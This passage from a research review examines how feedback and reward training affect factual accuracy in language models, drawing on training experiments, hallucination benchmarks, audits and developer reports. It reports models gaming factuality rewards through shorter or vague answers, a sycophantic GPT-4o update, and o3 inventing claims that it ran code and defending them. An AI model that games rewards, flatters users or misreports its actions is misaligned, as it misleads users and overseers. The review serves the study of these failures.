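The AI judge of overall quality gave accuracy little weight, as human raters often do. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one response, the judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Training on such scores made long answers less accurate.

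Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore on AlpacaEval doesn't show that it beats the three-part reward, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their comparison reward only as VeriScore and don't mention the three-part reward's terms for detail and quality. They also stopped training if any general test score fell by more than 10%, which may have helped preserve helpfulness.

Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing false ones. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA's questions about little-known subjects, the model abstained 55% of the time, and 40% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 22%.

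The reward alone doesn't explain this selectivity. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. Guessing therefore never earns more than abstaining, however confident the model is. The KL penalty keeps the model from refusing everything, because at the optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the relative probabilities they had before this training.

### Shrinking outputs and other shortcuts

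All-or-nothing rewards strongly favor short answers, because adding an uncertain claim can never raise the reward, however useful the claim would be. In the earlier example, a biography of 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, was entirely true only 36% of the time. A biography of five such claims would be entirely true 77% of the time. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a KL weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this.

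Wang and colleagues used a similar reward for long answers but required evidence to support every claim. Instead of using a KL penalty, they subtracted up to 0.2 if an answer lacked detail. This deduction is too small to stop answers from shrinking. Suppose a detailed answer has a 40% chance of being entirely correct and a bare one has an 80% chance. The detailed answer earns 0.4 on average, while the bare one earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ even after the full deduction.

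The effect on useful content varied by test. On FActScore, where the task is to write biographies, training cut Qwen3-4B's claims per answer from 16.6 to 8.0 but raised correct claims from about 4.8 to 6.1. On LongFact, where 90% of the model's claims were already correct, training removed about six correct claims per answer along with two false ones. The share of responses without any false claim rose on both tests, but this measure counts refusals as successes, and the trained model refused about 30% of the FActScore questions.

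The researchers tried two further remedies. Rewarding answers that an AI judge rated more informative than the original model's didn't increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge marked down the original model's answers for false details. Rewarding answers for making more claims did make them longer, but these answers were the least accurate on all three tests.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to explain whether a post broke a policy and then give a verdict. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but the researchers attribute this largely to the shorter explanations, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

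Starting with SFT kept the explanations well organized but led to more factual errors. The models wrote plausible arguments for the verdict that didn't follow from the policy. The experiment shows why evaluators need to report the number of correct claims as well as the error rate, but it doesn't test a factuality reward, because its reward didn't measure factual accuracy.

Models can also raise their factuality scores by making vague or irrelevant claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training with VeriScore favored trivially true statements and correct information that didn't answer the question. Rewarding the share of claims that retrieved text didn't contradict also made responses less relevant. When they replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's tendency to rate certain writing styles higher. A yes-or-no verdict leaves less room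 for small gains from style, but a response can still earn full reward if the checker misses a false claim.

### Checking the reasoning as well

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a reward meant to avoid reinforcing false claims in the reasoning. A language model scores each sentence of the reasoning on whether evidence supports it, and the reward adds the average of these scores to a score for the correctness of the answer.

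Wang and colleagues found that checking every claim in the reasoning helped when the prompt supplied a document but lowered performance on LongFact. They suspect that the checker counted tentative or later corrected statements as errors. Penalizing those statements may still have some value, since models in the memorization experiments described earlier learned retracted falsehoods as readily as other falsehoods. The researchers eventually had the model summarize its reasoning and checked the summary instead, which gave more balanced results.

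Wei and colleagues added a score for reasoning quality to the TruthRL reward. The quality score rose from 56.6 to 59.1, but the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 36.1 points.

### Helpfulness, creativity and variety

A model trained to be cautious about facts can stay cautious in tasks where invention is welcome. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for faithfulness, writing quality or both. A response is faithful if it contains only information supported by the supplied text. The first column gives the share of summaries with unsupported content, and the others give an AI judge's scores for creative writing and difficult general requests.

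| Reward | Unfaithful summaries | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

HARPO gives credit for good writing only if its reward model detects nothing unsupported in the response. Training also starts with mostly creative tasks and gradually shifts to tasks that require faithfulness. Reversing that order raised the creative-writing score to 34.3, but it also raised the rate of unfaithful summaries to 9.6%, higher than with no training.

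Yu and colleagues used the same reward model to train the language model and to judge the faithfulness of its responses. On a separate test with human labels, the reward model missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful responses, so a trained model could score well by making the kinds of errors that the reward model misses. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

The creative-writing score rates individual responses, so it doesn't show whether a model tells the same story every time. Policy-gradient training on a factual reward should still tend to favor the more common of two equally accurate answers. Wei and colleagues found that TruthRL made the model more confident in its outputs, which is consistent with a narrower output distribution. However, fewer of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

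### Facts outside the evidence

A factual reward can't separate true claims from false ones when its evidence covers neither. Chen, Asai and colleagues stored up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. If the model invents a detail that isn't in these pages, the checker finds no contradiction and the response can earn full reward. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring claims to be supported by the evidence, but their reward then penalizes true claims that are missing from it.

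If retrieved pages disagree about the date of an event, a checker that looks for contradictions may reject both dates and accept a vague answer. One that looks for support may accept either date as settled fact. A checker may also reward a popular misconception if the retrieved pages repeat it.

Stored evidence also becomes outdated. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a list of facts for each question before training starts. If a city elects a new mayor after the list is made, training with that list would reward the old name and penalize the new one. Searching the web during training would help only with changes that happen before training ends. After that, the model needs search results in its prompt or a way to recognize that its information may be old.

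This kind of reward is especially hard to apply to facts with little written evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped any training question with fewer than three usable pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects. The abstentions on PopQA suggest that caution learned on better-documented subjects can carry over to obscure ones, but the reward can't directly teach the model which of its claims about obscure subjects are true.

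## Tests, audits and developers' reports on deployed models

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models and tested one or two kinds of reward. Commercial chatbots are much larger, have gone through several kinds of feedback training, and can often search the web. They answer most simple factual questions correctly, but on obscure subjects they still make many claims that their sources don't support. Developers have reduced some kinds of false statement much more than others.

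### How much the test matters

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a harder test of factual accuracy because the leading models had nearly mastered the older ones. The table shows how much the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family depend on the test. The third row comes from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI released with GPT-5.2, and the others come from Fan and colleagues.

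| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking with web search | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 95.1% of answers right |
| GPT-5 family without web search | Long answers on well-documented topics (LongFact) | about 1% of claims hallucinated |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | 0.8% of claims wrong |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | HalluHard's questions about research papers | 52.6% of claims unsupported |

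The last two rows are for the same model. OpenAI counted wrong claims in answers to fairly ordinary prompts, while Fan and colleagues counted claims that a cited source didn't support, on questions chosen to be difficult. Even at the low rate in the third row, 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, because a response usually makes several claims.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counts errors and abstentions separately in its AA-Omniscience test. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 43% on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all the questions and declined to answer about 6%.

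By the same measure, the rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have since announced newer models, but these leading products of the same period differed greatly in how readily they guessed. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because a model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. Differences in post-training are a likely cause, though the test can't show which part was responsible.

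### Claims with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts include instructions for the chatbot to cite sources for its factual claims.

An automatic judge then looks for each cited source, reads the full text if it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers don't change over time. Few readers would notice the error without opening the paper.

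Code rarely comes with citations, so for programming the judge checks for invented packages and functions and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
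| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average, 30.2%. The figures for law, research and medicine include true claims with a wrong citation, and the average combines them with a programming figure that counts whole responses, so it isn't the share of the model's answers that are false.

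Web search removed most of the faulty references, cutting the share of Opus 4.5's claims that had one from 38.6% to 7.0% on research questions. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may therefore have found the right paper, seen only a summary, and filled in the details itself. Such a citation could mislead users more than an invented one, because someone who checks only that the paper exists will find it.

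Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search in programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it in law, although differences of two or three points could be chance.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. If it misjudged supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and the general picture would still hold.

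Outside programming, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, so part of the rise came from the model building on its earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, probably because the conversations started with broad requests and moved to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

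More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances for error.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

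Fan and colleagues also tested when models decline to answer. They wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some of them real but little known and others made up. Models usually declined more often when the item was made up, and they were more likely to give a false answer when it was real.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a faint trace of an obscure paper but none of an invented title. That trace gives a model some chance of guessing correctly, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules reward such guesses. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but its results affect how to interpret other tests of abstention, many of which use questions that have no answer. These include the tests Song and colleagues used to show that a small change in training restores refusal. A model could do well on such tests and still guess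 about obscure facts, which real users are more likely to ask about.

GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Reasoning therefore seems to make some models more cautious but not others.

### Audits of public information

Most tests use each question only once or a few times, so they can miss errors that appear in only some answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff hand-marked repeated answers from several chatbots to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

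The chatbots gave reliable and accurate answers to many of the questions. None repeated the central misinformation associated with some of the more sensitive topics. The errors were often outdated information presented as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied in all four nations. A reader who didn't already know the rules would have had no reason to doubt these answers.

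Daily repetition makes occasional errors easier to detect. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, asking once will probably not reveal the error, but asking every day for 70 days has a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. These can't be attributed to the output distribution alone, because search results may change between days and companies may update their products. Twenty-two questions are also too few to give a general accuracy rate.

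Chatbots seem to handle newer falsehoods less well than established ones. In an analysis from August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles correcting the claims.

A widely reported audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open* put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots in early 2025 and rated about half of the 250 answers as problematic, including about a fifth as highly problematic. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and developers have since replaced the models. The audit is evidence that leading chatbots of that time could be led into giving bad medical advice, but it doesn't measure how often current users receive it.

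### What developers report about their latest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI had newer models respond to the same conversations and measured how often they made any error and how often they repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was greatest when the models spent little time reasoning.

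OpenAI warns that error rates in this test will be much higher than in ordinary use, because it selected conversations where errors were likely. The selection can also favor a newer model. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, independently. On conversations chosen because the first model made an error, the second will still make errors in only 10%, so it will look far more accurate. The reports came from users of OpenAI's earlier models, so some of Astra's advantage over Sol may come from the selection.

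Like raters, users can report only the errors they notice, so the test probably includes few false statements that convinced everyone who read them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family, also makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a change in length makes this comparison harder to interpret. On HealthBench, a test of answers about health, GPT-6 Sol's responses were about 45% shorter, and its score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI attributes the drop to the answers covering fewer of the details in the grading criteria. If GPT-6 Sol's answers to the reported conversations were also shorter, part of its improvement may come from saying less, as happened with some of the factual rewards described earlier. This explanation is less likely for Astra, whose HealthBench answers were almost the same length as GPT-5.6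 Sol's and scored slightly higher.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where lower is better. These figures appear to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, not errors about the world, because the announcement describes a test of such claims on which Astra was three times less likely to mislead, and that matches the ratio of the two scores. The announcement gives no scores for other companies' models on this benchmark, so the result can't be used to rank products.

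Anthropic's most recent results for factual questions, which include abstentions, are in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. On questions it had to answer without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, a difference within the margin of error, but higher than that of every other Claude model.

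If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, a nearly unchanged score means that about half of the additional answers were right. By the threshold rule described earlier, such answers make the model less useful to anyone whom a wrong answer harms more than a right one helps, and the net score would not reflect this.

Factual caution and other kinds of honesty don't always improve together. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to invent the contents of a user's input or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to knowingly say something false when a developer told it to and it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

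### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of feedback making a product worse is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. After the update, ChatGPT was noticeably more flattering, endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

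According to the second post, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favor agreeable responses.

Adding a second reward can reverse which response training favors, depending on the weight the developer gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores correcting a user's mistake 0.3 points above agreeing with it, while user ratings score agreement 1 point above correction. If user ratings make up 10% of the combined reward, correction still leads by $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.17$ points. At 30%, agreement leads by 0.09. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first mixture would multiply the odds of a correction by 2.3 at the optimum, and the second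 would multiply the odds of agreement by 1.6.

OpenAI released the update after it did well on standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and had no specific test for sycophancy. The trial had much the same weakness as the reward, since both depended on how users reacted to individual responses.

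This is stronger evidence than most observations of deployed systems, because the behavior appeared after a known change and OpenAI removed it by reversing that change. Laboratory evidence that raters prefer agreement also makes the explanation plausible. But the update combined several changes, including changes to the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI reversed them all at once. It didn't publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the user ratings. The case also mostly concerned flattery and bad advice, and OpenAI didn't report how much the update lowered accuracy on factual questions.

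Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, treat behavioral problems as a reason to delay one, and take testers' impressions more seriously. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that sycophancy in a sample of real conversations was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. More recently, Anthropic described hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. These reports suggest that feedback can reduce sycophancy when the reward measures it, though each company tested its own product.

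### More answers and more errors in o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, also released in April 2025, made more factual errors than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The first two columns of the table come from OpenAI's system card for the two models. The last column is the remainder, assuming the first two are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
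|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

News reports focused on the doubling of the hallucination rate between o1 and o3. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table supports this, since o3's rate of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's and its rate of wrong answers was 17 points higher. o3 ranks first if only right answers count, but o1 leads by 31 to 26 if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones.

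The explanation fits o4-mini less well, because it gave fewer right answers than o1 despite attempting more questions. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's smaller size, since smaller models usually know less about the world. Its higher error rate may therefore come from both less knowledge and a greater readiness to answer when it doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning could produce that readiness. OpenAI used large amounts of it to train these models to reason, and Song and colleagues found that training only on solvable problems can nearly eliminate refusals. But o1 also went through reinforcement learning, and the three models may differ in size, pretraining data and other details that OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The PersonQA results are what one would expect from rewarding correct answers, but they don't show that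 the reward caused them.

Comparisons with later models show that more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lead to more guessing. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined 1%. OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5 system card that gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer factual errors per claim than o3 on prompts like those of real users. The change can also go in the opposite direction, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

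### False claims about actions

Language models can also make false statements about what they have done. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a version of o3 before its release and described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). Transluce had given the model no way to run code, but it often claimed to have run some, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT to do so. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

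Transluce found similar claims in the output of other OpenAI reasoning models. They were more common there than in the output of the GPT models it tested, which suggests that something in the reasoning models' training or design encouraged them. Its researchers offered several explanations. One is that a reward that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize a false account of how the model found it. Another is that a model that learned to use a code tool during training may describe using one even when it isn't available.

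Another of Transluce's explanations is that OpenAI's system removed o3's reasoning from the conversation after each answer. When a user asked how the model had reached an earlier result, it no longer had that reasoning and could only report that it was missing or make up an account. Feedback might affect which of these it did, but couldn't restore the missing reasoning. Transluce presented these explanations as hypotheses and didn't test them by training models.

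To reduce such claims, OpenAI later trained GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for saying so. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. It reported that o3 still gave confident answers about 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The approach is similar to that of Song and colleagues, who added unanswerable problems to the training data, and OpenAI's result is consistent with theirs.

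The latest models have continued to improve on such tests. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that needs web search while the search tool isn't working, and measures how often the final answer fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it 10 times as often as Astra. On programming tasks designed to encourage misreporting of the work done, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements roughly four times as often as Astra.

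OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products, so the difference comes from the models. But users can't infer from the ratios how often they will see the behavior, and OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke it. Developers can much more easily record whether a tool worked than whether a claim about an obscure person is true. That may be one reason false claims about actions have fallen so sharply while obscure facts remain difficult.

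### Separating feedback from other causes

Tests of finished products show that models still produce falsehoods after feedback training, but they rarely show where a particular falsehood came from. For example, the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, so without search the model has no information about a policy that changed in August. An outdated answer about that policy would result from the training cutoff, not from feedback.

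The errors about the United Kingdom's four nations also have several possible explanations. The web may have much more writing about England than about Northern Ireland, so a base model might favor the rule for England before any feedback-based training. A search engine might return mostly pages about England. Raters might prefer a short answer without exceptions. Each would produce the same wrong answer, so Full Fact's method can't distinguish them.

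Fan and colleagues measured how much web search changes the hallucination rate by testing the same models with and without it. The rate was also lower for larger models, at 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Larger models can store more facts, but the three models may also differ in training. Users and outside researchers can't make a similar comparison with and without feedback training, because companies usually don't release the base models behind their products.

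Even access to a base model wouldn't settle the question alone, because SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning all come between it and the product. Developers can run more precise comparisons. For example, OpenAI could have tested its explanation of the GPT-4o update by retraining the model with every change except the user ratings. Developers may run such tests internally, but the reports on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-6 Astra mostly compare one finished model with another.
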